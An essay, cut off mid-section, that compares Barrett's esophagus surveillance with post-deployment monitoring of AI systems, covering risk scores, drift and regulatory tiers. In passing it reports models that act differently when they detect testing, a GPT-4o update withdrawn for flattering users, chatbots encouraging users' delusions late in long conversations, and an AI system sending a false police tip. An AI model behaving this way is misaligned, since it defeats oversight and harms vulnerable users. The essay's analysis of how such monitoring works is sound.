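# Barrett's esophagus surveillance as a model for monitoring AI systems

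## Barrett's surveillance and the conditions for it to work

Barrett's esophagus is a condition in which a different type of tissue replaces the normal lining of the lower gullet, usually after long-term acid reflux. It is the only recognised precursor of esophageal adenocarcinoma, a cancer that kills most of the people who get it. Only a small minority of people with Barrett's esophagus develop the cancer, so doctors examine patients every few years with a camera and biopsies, and treat only those whose tissue has started to become cancerous.

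AI systems raise a similar problem. A system may behave well when a company tests it and puts it into use, then worsen over months without anyone noticing until it causes harm. An obvious response is to check it again at set intervals, as doctors have long done with Barrett's esophagus. Their programme is not an established model for AI, and whether it would be a good one is an open question. Two facts weigh against it. An AI system can change overnight when its developer updates it, and the first randomised trial of Barrett's surveillance, published in 2025, found no survival benefit.

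### How the tissue changes

The esophagus is normally lined with layers of flat cells. In Barrett's esophagus, column-shaped cells like those of the intestine replace them. Katzka (2026), in *Winning the battle against Barrett esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma*, describes the change as probably an adaptation to acid. The new tissue tolerates acid better than the old, so the patient may well feel better while the risk of cancer rises.

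American doctors diagnose Barrett's esophagus when column-shaped cells reach at least one centimetre above the junction with the stomach and a biopsy contains goblet cells, which are typical of the intestine (*Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus*). British and Japanese doctors do not require goblet cells (*Associations Between Non-Genetic Risk Factors and DNA Methylation Alterations in Barrett's Esophagus*), which is one reason published figures on the condition differ. Prevalence estimates range from 1–2% of the general population (*Precision Care in Screening, Surveillance, and Overall Management of Barrett's Esophagus*) to about 5% of Americans (*Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus*).

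The *American Gastroenterological Association Clinical Practice Guideline* (Wani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025 draft for public comment) calls the route to cancer "stepwise and probabilistic". The steps run from Barrett's tissue without dysplasia to low-grade dysplasia, then high-grade dysplasia, then invasive cancer. Dysplasia is abnormal cell growth short of invasive cancer. A pathologist grades it by eye under a microscope, and the two grades differ in degree. According to *Surveillance in Barrett Esophagus* (Gindea, Birla and colleagues, 2014), the cell nuclei in low-grade dysplasia stain darkly and have irregular edges but keep their normal orientation, and the glands crowd together somewhat. In high-grade dysplasia the nuclei lose their orientation, the crowding is marked, and the cells no longer mature as they near the surface.

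"Probabilistic" is the more important half of the description, because most patients never progress to the next stage. Namikawa, Sverrisdottir and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Neoplastic Progression in Barrett's Esophagus*, traced patients across Iceland. Of 1,258 who had no dysplasia at diagnosis, 35 progressed to low-grade dysplasia, 8 to high-grade dysplasia and 15 to cancer over a median of five years. The other 1,200 showed no progression. Even among the 65 patients who had low-grade dysplasia at diagnosis, 58 did not progress. In a separate cohort of 914 patients, followed for a mean of 5.7 years in *Impact of a diagnosis of 'low-grade dysplasia' in patients with Barrett's esophagus*, about 80% were free of dysplasia at every endoscopy.

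Some cancers may develop too quickly for surveillance to follow them through the steps. Katzka relays a proposal that there are two routes to cancer. The slow route, which would account for 46% of cases, is the textbook sequence, in which a long stretch of Barrett's tissue moves through the grades in order. In the other 54%, a small patch that an endoscopist could easily overlook would undergo sudden, large-scale genetic damage and become an aggressive cancer. The evidence is hard to interpret because a cancer that seems to have appeared suddenly may have been missed at the previous examination. Katzka thinks missed cancers are the better explanation for the many that are found within a year of a first endoscopy.

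### Why stage at diagnosis matters so much

Five-year survival for esophageal adenocarcinoma is about 20% according to Wani and colleagues and about 22% according to Katzka, who reports little change in three decades.

Survival is much lower once esophageal cancer has spread. *Cancer of the Esophagus (Invasive)*, from the US National Cancer Institute's SEER statistics programme, reports five-year relative survival for 2010–2016 of 47.1% for cancers still confined to the esophagus, 25.2% for those with regional spread and 4.9% for those that had reached distant parts of the body. Relative survival compares patients with people who do not have the cancer, as the American Cancer Society explains. These figures cover all esophageal cancers, not adenocarcinoma alone.

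Survival is poor even in the most favourable group, at 47%, probably because of anatomy. Lymph vessels, which can carry cancer cells away, extend into the inner lining of the gullet. Katzka puts the chance that a tumour has already spread at about 5% while it is in the most superficial layer and up to 20% once it reaches the layer below, so a tumour classed as "localized" can still be late. Namikawa and colleagues cite five-year survival of around 80% for early-stage cancers removed through an endoscope or by surgery.

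Survival by stage overstates the benefit of early detection, however. If a test finds a cancer two years sooner but the patient dies on the same day they would have anyway, survival measured from diagnosis rises by two years even though the patient lived no longer. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. The stage figures make it plausible that finding the cancer early saves lives, but the only way to show that it does is to compare death rates between people under surveillance and people outside it.

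### Screening, surveillance and one patient's path

Screening means looking for a condition in undiagnosed people, while surveillance means examining people at set intervals after they are diagnosed with a precursor condition. The two need separate justifications, and surveillance can only help people already diagnosed with Barrett's esophagus. Katzka cites a review of 12 studies in which only about 5% of patients having surgery for esophageal adenocarcinoma already knew they had Barrett's esophagus.

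Suppose a 62-year-old man has had reflux for ten years, smokes and is obese. *The Impact of Neoadjuvant Chemoradiation Therapy on Non-Tumorous Barrett's Dysplasia* reports that the American College of Gastroenterology recommends a single screening endoscopy for people with chronic reflux and at least three risk factors. Being male, smoking and obesity count as three, so he has the endoscopy.

The endoscopist passes a camera down a patient's throat and sees salmon-coloured tissue reaching five centimetres up from the stomach, where the lining should be pink. They measure the tissue, inspect it slowly and take biopsies by the Seattle protocol, which requires one from each of four quadrants at every one to two centimetres, plus any visible lesion. Five centimetres of tissue yields roughly 12 to 20 tiny samples, which a pathologist then examines.

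The next step depends on the grade. If there is no dysplasia, the man begins surveillance, with his next appointment in three years (it would be five if his Barrett's segment were shorter than three centimetres). If the pathologist reports low-grade dysplasia, an expert colleague should confirm it, and closer surveillance or treatment follows. Doctors treat high-grade dysplasia or very early cancer through the endoscope. They inject saline under a visible lesion to lift it, cut it off with a snare, and destroy the remaining Barrett's tissue with heat or cold so that normal lining can grow back.

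If the man's samples are clean, he returns at 65, 68 and 71 for the same sequence. Between appointments nobody examines him unless symptoms bring him in for what doctors call an at-need examination. When he reaches his mid-seventies, he and his doctor should begin to discuss stopping. Wani and colleagues advise this because the likely benefit falls with age and the risks of the procedure rise.

### What the risk amounts to

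Published estimates of the annual risk of cancer for patients without dysplasia range from about 0.1% to 0.5%. *Incidence of adenocarcinoma among patients with Barrett's esophagus* (2011) followed all 11,028 patients with the condition in Denmark between 1992 and 2009, for a median of 5.2 years. Patients without dysplasia developed cancer at a rate of 1.0 per 1,000 person-years, or 0.1% a year, compared with 5.1 per 1,000 for those with low-grade dysplasia at their first endoscopy. Guidelines at the time assumed 0.5% a year, and the Danish researchers concluded that their result called surveillance of patients without dysplasia into question. *Risk of malignant progression in Barrett's esophagus patients* (Bhat, Coleman and colleagues, 2011) found rates in Northern Ireland of 0.17% a year without dysplasia and 1.40% with low-grade dysplasia. These rates include progression to high-grade dysplasia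 as well as cancer, so the rates for cancer alone would be lower.

Part of the disagreement comes from how intensively researchers look for cancer. Kroep, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2015), in *An Accurate Cancer Incidence in Barrett's Esophagus*, built a simulation of the disease and adjusted it to match the population studies, which gave 0.19% a year over the first five years. When they simulated the same disease under a prospective study design, with more endoscopies, they got 0.36%. Length of follow-up also affects the estimate. Over 20 years, both designs gave about 0.63–0.65% a year, and 9.1–9.5% of the simulated patients developed cancer. Wani and colleagues rely partly on this work when they use 0.6%, which is above the usual range.

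At a constant annual cancer risk *p*, 1,000 patients would develop 1,000 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^10) cancers over ten years, ignoring deaths from other causes.

| Annual risk | Basis | Cancers per 1,000 patients in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Danish cohort, no dysplasia | 10 |
| 0.24% | 15 cancers in 1,258 patients over about five years (Namikawa and colleagues) | 24 |
| 0.5% | Top of the usual published range | 49 |
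| 0.6% | Wani and colleagues | 58 |

Across the usual range, between 951 and 990 of the 1,000 never get the cancer in that time. With an appointment every three years, they would have about 3,000 repeat endoscopies between them, or one cancer for every 60 to 300 procedures if the endoscopies catch every cancer. Deaths from other causes would lower the number of cancers further. Risk also varies widely between patients. Wani and colleagues cite a pooled analysis that found annual rates of 0.06% for Barrett's segments under three centimetres and 0.31% for longer ones. A Swedish register study, *Esophageal abnormalities and the risk for gastroesophageal cancers*, found 1.4 cancers per 1,000 person-years in men and 0.3 in women. At a specialist centre in Cambridge, by contrast, 109 of 969 patients progressed to high-grade dysplasia or cancer, according to *Surveillance of Barrett's Esophagus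 Patients in an Expert Center*.

All these rates exclude cancers found at the first examination. In Denmark, doctors diagnosed 131 cancers within a year of the first endoscopy and 66 in all the years afterwards. In Iceland, 49 of 68 cancers were already present when doctors diagnosed the Barrett's esophagus.

### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model is a large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input such as a question into an output. People use a deployed AI system, which consists of the model, its system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs it), filters, tools such as web search, memory of earlier conversations and the software that serves it all. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. A company can attach the same product name to one snapshot in March and another in April. An update is a change that someone makes to the model or to the parts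 of the system around it. Drift is a change over time in how the deployed system behaves, whatever the cause.

Unlike tissue, a model snapshot's weights do not change with age. Drift has to come from somewhere else: an update, accumulated memory, changes to a website that a tool reads, or new users with new kinds of questions.

Developers commonly test AI systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tests do not settle how a system will behave in use. They wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good answer later. A deployed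 system also has many interacting components that a test of the model alone does not cover. Some models can detect that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, so they may behave differently when they are not.

NIST AI 800-4 uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement, continuous or not, and "post-deployment" for the period after a system goes into at least partial operation. It covers AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, with particular attention to advanced generative systems, and excludes broad social indicators and economic trends. Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A Barrett's-style programme would belong mostly under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended, and partly under security, where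 they place the detection of deceptive behaviour.

The document draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but much weaker evidence of how often deployed systems get worse, which it does not measure. It lists drift as hard to detect. Its open questions include how often to monitor, and whether to do so at set intervals, as Barrett's surveillance mainly does, or in response to events.

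### Five conditions

Periodic surveillance can do its job only if five things are true:

1. The examiner sees the same subject at each visit.
2. The problem has an early stage that an examiner can recognise.
3. The samples represent the whole.
4. The detectable phase is longer than the interval between visits.
5. The remedy works better early than late.

Take any one of them away and the man with the five-centimetre segment gets little or nothing from his appointments.

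A patient's esophagus at 65 is the same one his doctor examined at 62, so a clean result at one visit remains useful evidence until the next. With an AI product, this continuity depends on the company. If the product name now refers to a different snapshot, last year's results describe a different model, and testing is needed to find out how far they apply to the new one.

An early stage is useful for surveillance only if it helps predict what comes later. In the Danish cohort, low-grade dysplasia was associated with a fivefold higher rate of cancer. The AI equivalent would be a minor, measurable oddity that is more common in systems that later cause harm. Identifying one requires a baseline of normal behaviour, and participants in the NIST workshops said that both baselines and thresholds for action still needed work.

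Sampling is a problem in both fields because nobody can examine everything. The Seattle protocol spreads a limited number of biopsies over a surface of known size. The possible inputs to an AI system have no comparable surface, so it is unclear what it would mean to spread tests evenly across them. Unlike tissue, an AI system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), so even a very large sample may represent only its behavior under test.

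The detectable phase is the time between the moment a test could first find a problem and the moment the problem causes harm or symptoms. Suppose the phase lasts *d*, examinations come every *T*, and the problem is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle. The chance that an examination falls inside the phase is then *d*/*T* if *d* is shorter than *T*, and 1 otherwise. A two-year phase with three-year visits gives a two-in-three chance, even with a perfect test. If a fault in an AI system takes a month to cause harm and the system is examined once a year, the chance is one in twelve. For an update that makes a system harmful the same day, the chance is close to zero on any practical schedule. A triggered test, run when something changes rather than on a fixed date, is better for such cases.

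Finally, finding a problem early has to allow a better response. In Barrett's esophagus, doctors can treat early disease through an endoscope with a snare and heat, while late disease may require surgery to remove the esophagus or be incurable. The benefit is less clear for AI. A developer who has kept an earlier snapshot of the system can often restore it, and that may be as easy after six months of bad behaviour as after one day. The gain from catching the problem early would then be the harm users avoid, which would depend on how much damage the system does per day and how much of it anyone can undo.

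## Which patients and which AI systems to watch

Endoscopists have limited time, so they try to spend it on the patients most likely to develop cancer. They can estimate who those patients are because researchers have followed thousands of people with Barrett's esophagus and counted how many progressed. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI systems. Laws and company policies divide AI systems into tiers, but mainly by how much damage a system could do rather than how likely it is to get worse.

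### What raises a patient's risk

Dysplasia is the strongest of the usual predictors. *Neoplastic Progression Risk in Females With Barrett’s Esophagus* pooled individual records of 7,175 patients followed for a median of 3.8 years. Among men, 5.5% of those without dysplasia at the start progressed to high-grade dysplasia or cancer, compared with 17.5% of those with low-grade dysplasia. Among women, the figures were 3.4% and 13.2%.

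Risk also rises with the length of the Barrett's segment, probably because a longer segment has more tissue in which a cancer can start. *Is Malignant Potential of Barrett's Esophagus Predictable by Endoscopy Findings?* lists six studies, which estimated that each extra centimetre raised the risk or odds of progression by 11% to 39%. Two of the six found an increase of 16%, a rate at which five more centimetres would roughly double the risk.

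Men progress more often than women, but estimates of the difference vary. The pooled study found a rate 1.44 times as high in men after adjusting for other factors. The Swedish register study found a rate more than four times as high, but it counted only cancers.

Some factors make a person more likely to have Barrett's esophagus without making the condition more likely to progress. Obesity may be one. A 2017 review of progression studies, reported by ACP Gastroenterology (2017), found no association between obesity and progression, and smoking was the only reversible risk factor it identified. Family history is also mainly a reason to screen. *A Practical Guide to Incorporating Novel Barrett’s Screening/Surveillance Tools into Clinical Practice* (White and Strauss Starling, 2026) lists it among the screening criteria in current guidelines, but neither of the two progression scores described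 below includes it. Only one of those scores includes age.

Guidelines use little of this information. They set the interval between endoscopies by dysplasia and the length of the abnormal lining. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) does not recommend surveillance when that length is less than one centimetre.

### A risk score, worked through

Parasa, Vennalaganti and colleagues, in *Development and Validation of a Model to Determine Risk of Progression* (2018), built a score called Progression in Barrett's Esophagus (PIB). They started with 4,584 patients at five American centres and one Dutch one. They excluded people with less than a year of follow-up, and anyone with high-grade dysplasia or cancer diagnosed within the past year, whose disease was probably there from the beginning. Over a median of 5.9 years, 154 of the remaining 2,697 patients developed high-grade dysplasia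 or cancer, a rate of 0.95% a year.

Medical Algorithms' *Model of Parasa et al for Predicting Progression of Barrett's Esophagus* gives points for the four factors that predicted progression well enough to be included: 9 for being male, 5 for smoking, 1 for each centimetre of Barrett's tissue and 11 for confirmed low-grade dysplasia. The total puts the patient in one of three bands. The figures in the last column below are based on a constant annual risk and don't account for deaths from other causes.

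| Points | Band | Annual risk of high-grade dysplasia or cancer | Patients per 1,000 who progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Low | 0.13% | 13 |
| 11–20 | Intermediate | 0.73% | 71 |
| Over 20 | High | 2.1% | 191 |

The 62-year-old smoker with a five-centimetre segment and no dysplasia scores 9 + 5 + 5 = 19, which is intermediate. (Parasa and colleagues used almost the same patient as an example, according to MDedge's *Model predicted Barrett’s esophagus progression*.) A finding of low-grade dysplasia would raise his score to 30 and his annual risk to 2.1%. A woman who had never smoked, with the same segment and no dysplasia, would score 5.

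The risk bands are less precise than their decimal places suggest. If the endoscopist measured the man's segment as seven centimetres instead of five, he would move to the high band and his estimated risk would nearly triple. The score also gives as many points for being male as for nine centimetres of Barrett's tissue. Even at 11% per centimetre, the lowest published estimate, nine centimetres would multiply the risk by about 2.6, well above the multiplier of 1.44 that the pooled study found for being male. Only 16% of the patients used to develop the score were women (about 430 people), so its estimates for women are less certain.

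The c-statistic is the usual measure of how well the score separates patients who will progress from those who won't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who progressed had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Parasa and colleagues got 0.76. *Predicting the Risk of Esophageal Adenocarcinoma in People With Barrett Esophagus* (Ebell, 2025) reports that the figure fell to 0.70 in patients from Northern Ireland, whose data had not been used to build the score. At that level, the score is useful for ranking groups of patients but weak for predicting what will happen to one person.

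Ebell also describes another score, the Barrett's Esophagus Assessment of Risk, based on 2,591 patients. It gives one point each for being male and for being 70 or older, and two points each for a segment over three centimetres, for not taking acid-suppressing proton pump inhibitors, and for a yeast infection of the esophagus. Three points count as high risk. The 62-year-old gets three points for his sex and segment length alone, which puts him at high risk on this score but intermediate risk on the other. This score had a better c-statistic, 0.81, but nobody had tested it prospectively in a new population.

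### A sponge to decide who needs the endoscope

These scores use facts about the patient and what an endoscopist has already found. A newer approach is to collect cells cheaply and use them to decide who needs an endoscopy soon.

The patient swallows a capsule on a thread. The capsule dissolves in the stomach and releases a small mesh sponge, which a nurse pulls back up through the esophagus. Tan writes in *Optimising surveillance in Barrett's oesophagus* that the sponge collects about a million cells and that the test takes under ten minutes without sedation. Pathologists look for atypia (cells that appear abnormal under a microscope) and for abnormalities in p53, a protein that helps prevent tumours.

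Tan, Ross-Innes and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarker risk stratification with capsule sponge in the surveillance of Barrett’s oesophagus*, tested this on 910 patients at 13 British hospitals. All were already under surveillance and had shown no dysplasia at their last endoscopy. Each patient had both the sponge test and an endoscopy, so the researchers could compare the results. They based the rules for sorting patients on earlier work by Pilonis, Killcoyne and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a Cytosponge biomarker panel to prioritise endoscopic Barrett's oesophagus surveillance*. Because they fixed these rules in advance, the result is more convincing than if they had chosen the cut-offs after seeing the data.

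| Risk group | Basis | Patients | Dysplasia or cancer at endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Atypia or abnormal p53 | 138 (15%) | 37.7% |
| Moderate | Neither marker, but age, sex and segment length suggest risk | 283 (31%) | About 6.7% (interim data) |
| Low | Neither marker and no such clinical risk | 489 (54%) | 2.2% |

The moderate figure is the total minus the other two groups in *Prospective Evaluation of Biomarker Risk Stratification using Capsule Sponge* (2025), an interim report on 796 patients. It is approximate because the interim and final counts do not match exactly. Under the report's clinical rule, a man without either marker belongs in the moderate group if his Barrett's tissue extends more than five centimetres at its longest point or covers the full circumference for at least three. The 62-year-old would probably belong in this group.

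Only 0.4% of the low-risk group had high-grade dysplasia or cancer, which needs treatment. Among patients with both atypia and abnormal p53, 85% had dysplasia or cancer, according to The Hospitalist. Tan and colleagues concluded that low-risk patients could have the sponge test instead of endoscopy. These patients would stay under surveillance and have an endoscopy if a later sponge result was abnormal.

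The study's main weakness is that it measured disease already present and did not follow low-risk patients for years to see how many developed cancer. Doctors therefore cannot tell from it how long a clean sponge result remains reassuring. The comparison also depends on endoscopy, which misses around 10% of dysplasia and cancer, Rebecca Fitzgerald, who led the research, told GI & Hepatology News. In the interim data, clinicians considered the sponge result when scheduling endoscopies, and endoscopists who knew that result may have searched harder in the high-risk group. That group contained 49 of the 78 patients with dysplasia. The other 29 would have waited longer for an endoscopy if doctors had examined only the high-risk group promptly. Fitzgerald also holds patents on the test and shares in Cyted Health, the company that processes the samples.

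*Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus* treats the sponge more cautiously, as a tool for finding undiagnosed Barrett's esophagus and not as a substitute for endoscopic surveillance. That judgement concerns a version of the test that uses a stain to identify Barrett's tissue, without the p53 and atypia results that Tan and colleagues used. The Dutch guideline goes further than either position and no longer recommends routine endoscopic surveillance for low-risk patients, as Moral-Villarejo and Ortiz-Fernandez-Sordo (2026) report in *Rethinking Barrett's Surveillance When Surveillance Is Most Questioned*.

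### Most cancers arise outside the watched group

Better sorting within the programme does not help people outside it, who account for most of the cancers. In *Winning the battle against Barrett esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma*, Katzka cites a review of 12 studies in which 5% of 1,503 surgical patients, or roughly 75, had a known diagnosis of Barrett's esophagus. *Impact of Barrett oesophagus diagnoses and endoscopies on oesophageal cancer survival* reports nearly the same proportion from British medical records: 78 of 1,476 patients with adenocarcinoma (5.3%) had an earlier Barrett's diagnosis. White and Strauss Starling give a higher figure, about 12%.

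Based on these figures, even if surveillance had prevented every death among people already diagnosed with Barrett's esophagus, it could not have helped the other 88–95% of patients.

Widening the screening criteria is difficult. Most guidelines require chronic reflux, but 30–50% of people with Barrett's esophagus or the cancer do not have chronic symptoms. White and Strauss Starling cite an evaluation in which four current guidelines would have identified only 39–43% of people with Barrett's esophagus. An American guideline from 2011 dropped the reflux requirement and suggested screening anyone with two risk factors. It identified everyone with the condition, but its specificity was 0.2%, so it would also have sent 998 of every 1,000 people without it for an endoscopy.

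An AI monitoring programme could have the same problem. If regulators and companies watch only the systems they have already classed as dangerous, the programme's value depends on how many serious failures come from those systems. The current tiers show which systems the programme would cover.

### How laws and companies sort AI systems

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

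California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines compute and revenue in a similar way.

AI companies' own frameworks rely more on testing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", and Anthropic has used similar thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. Staff might test how much a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards.

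| Sorting test | Who uses it | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU, California, New York | A proxy for capability, and so for possible damage |
| Developer's revenue | California, New York | Mainly whether the company can afford to comply |
| Dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Measured ability to cause or assist severe harm |

None of these has been shown to predict drift in the way that low-grade dysplasia has been shown to predict cancer. Training compute helps predict how capable a model will be, but this does not establish whether a model trained with 10^26 operations is more likely to deteriorate in use than one trained with 10^24, and the laws do not depend on whether it is. Capability tests are closer to a clinical measurement because they examine the model itself, but a model that is very capable of causing harm may still be very unlikely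 to do so.

Sorting AI systems by possible damage still makes sense. Barrett's patients all face the same cancer, so ranking them by their chance of getting it is reasonable, but AI failures vary enormously in cost. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a 10% annual chance of a fault that would cost $100,000, while an AI agent with access to a bank's systems has a 1% chance of one that would cost $100 million. The expected annual losses are $10,000 and $1 million, so the agent deserves more attention even though it is a tenth as likely to fail.

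The tiers cover only the damage half of that calculation, and they can miss systems where the chance of failure is high. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, under a lower safety level than its larger models of the time, but Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, as Fortune reported that October. Altered models are another gap. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, usually takes far less.

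### Candidate risk factors for drift

Risk factors for drift have to be identified separately. The obvious candidates are features that let a system's behaviour change, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Updates have the clearest connection to drift. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users excessively. But systems that are updated more often don't necessarily drift more, because a company that updates every week may make smaller changes and correct its mistakes sooner than one that updates twice a year. A useful score would probably need to record the size of each update as well as the number of updates.

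Researchers have found in experiments that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. The experiments do not show what proportion of ordinary commercial fine-tuning jobs have this effect.

Access to tools gives a system more ways to fail. A model that searches the web can change its answers because a website has changed, and one that can send emails can act on a bad answer. Rao and colleagues count tools among the components that enlarge a system's attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could interfere with it. This is a good reason to expect more failures, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

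The case for watching AI systems with long-term memory is mostly indirect. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Memory that carries over between conversations might have a similar effect if mistaken or manipulative material builds up in it. It might also help if the system remembers corrections. A convincing test would compare the same model snapshot with memory on and off over several months of similar use.

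The number of users probably belongs in the estimate of how much damage a system could do. If one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong, a system with 100,000 conversations a day has a serious failure about every ten days, and one with 100 million has 100 a day, though both fail at the same rate per conversation. The larger system will also attract more complaints and journalists, so its failures are more likely to be discovered. Similarly, studies of Barrett's esophagus with more endoscopies find more cancer.

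On present evidence, updates and fine-tuning are the best candidates for predicting a change in behaviour. Tool access and user numbers are more useful for estimating how far the harm would spread. None of the five factors has a point value like those in the PIB score, because nobody has the data to calculate one.

### The missing denominator

Parasa and colleagues could calculate an annual risk because they knew about the 2,543 patients who did not progress as well as the 154 who did. Public evidence about AI systems consists mostly of failures. Rao and colleagues list reports of false claims, flattery and security breaches in deployed systems, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of similar systems that worked properly.

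Leaving out the number of systems in each group can reverse a conclusion. If a database held 40 serious failures in systems with long-term memory and 10 in systems without it, memory would look four times as dangerous. But if there were 40,000 systems with memory and only 2,000 without, the failure rates would be 0.1% and 0.5%, so the systems with memory would fail one-fifth as often.

Secrecy is part of the obstacle. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents. A large developer knows how many conversations it handles and could calculate some failure rates, but outsiders usually cannot.

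Even with full disclosure, researchers would have to decide what counts as one system. Patients are easy to count, but ten thousand companies may build products on the same snapshot, and if it has a fault, all of those products may fail in the same week. Treating them as independent cases would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Researchers would also need an agreed endpoint. High-grade dysplasia is an imperfect category, but pathologists have a shared description of it, whereas companies may disagree about whether a given failure is serious or a minor bug.

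Time is another obstacle. Statisticians often want at least ten failures for each factor they test, so the five candidates above would need about 50. If 1% of systems failed each year, close to the rate at which Parasa's patients progressed, that would take 5,000 system-years of observation. The patients in that study entered the database between 1985 and 2014, and the human esophagus changed little in that time. But if an AI cohort took even five years to assemble, few people would still be using the models in it.

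AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can copy a snapshot of a system, give one copy memory or an extra round of fine-tuning, leave the other alone and compare the two. Such experiments could show much faster than a cohort study which factors cause behaviour to change. They would not show how often deployed systems fail in a year of ordinary use. To measure that, someone would have to enter each system in a register on the day it went into service and follow the ones that never caused trouble as carefully as the ones that did.

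## Gradual and sudden change in deployed AI systems

A register of AI systems would be useful only if each entry still referred to the same system a year later. Hospitals can assume this about their patients, whereas an AI product may change slowly or overnight. Regular examinations suit slow change, but most well-documented changes are sudden.

### Slow change around a fixed model

Doctors already have to deal with drift in their own AI tools. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. The paper distinguishes three types of drift by what has changed statistically. Here X stands for the model's inputs, such as a scan, and y for the outcome it should predict, such as cancer.

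- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), so the model meets inputs unlike those in its training data. If a clinic tests eyesight with a light box, for example, the readings shift as the bulb dims over the years.
- Target drift is a change in P(y). The disease becomes more or less common, or hospitals start recording it differently.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), so the same input should now lead to a different answer. This can happen when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

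A model can become less useful even if it responds to every input as before. For example, a model might flag 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the model raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If that number later falls to 20, the model raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 50% to about 16%.

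However, the clearest measured case in the review was sudden. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a retrospective study of an AI system for breast cancer screening, which began to recall three times as many patients after a software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images. The AI model had not changed, so checking its weights would have found nothing wrong.

What people ask chatbots has changed too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) noted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 OpenAI analysis in which 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, a share that had risen quickly. Neither source measures whether the answers got worse as a result, but a shift in use could raise the failure rate without any change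 in the model. If a chatbot mishandles one in 1,000 work questions and one in 100 personal ones, it fails 55 times in 10,000 conversations when half are personal and 73 times when 70% are. A test with a fixed mix of questions would miss this increase.

No comparable measurement exists for accumulated memory. OpenAI reported that users' stored memory had made excessive flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that memory contributes to harmful conversations but could not test this, because they ran every conversation in ChatGPT's temporary mode to stop one from influencing the next. This is good experimental practice, but it means they tested a system without the history that builds up in a long-standing user's account.

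Researchers know more about long conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was clean and the first violation came later. A test of only the opening replies would have missed the violations in all 229. The researchers selected these conversations for that pattern, so the number does not measure how common it is.

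Kirgis and colleagues tracked changes turn by turn in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a trusting user with delusional, conspiratorial or speculative ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally likely overall to suggest outside help, but GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. The two models encouraged delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. In one GPT-4o conversation, a research assistant noted early attempts to calm the user and recommend professional help, followed by rapid escalation after about the seventh turn.

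This kind of deterioration takes about an hour, and a new conversation without memory starts afresh. Detecting it therefore depends more on including long conversations in the examination than on repeating the examination every few months. It would contribute to slow drift only if people's conversations grew longer over the years, or if memory carried the effects from one conversation to the next.

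Chatbots are exposed to changes in their connected tools and data, such as the websites they search, just as the breast screening model was exposed to changes in the mammography machine. The breast screening case is still the best measured example of this effect, but it involved a medical model with one source of data. It is unknown how quickly ordinary chatbots drift for this reason.

### Slow change across releases

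A gradual trend can also appear across a series of models, even if no individual model changes after its release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported such a trend in how easily people can oversee models. Its researchers call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

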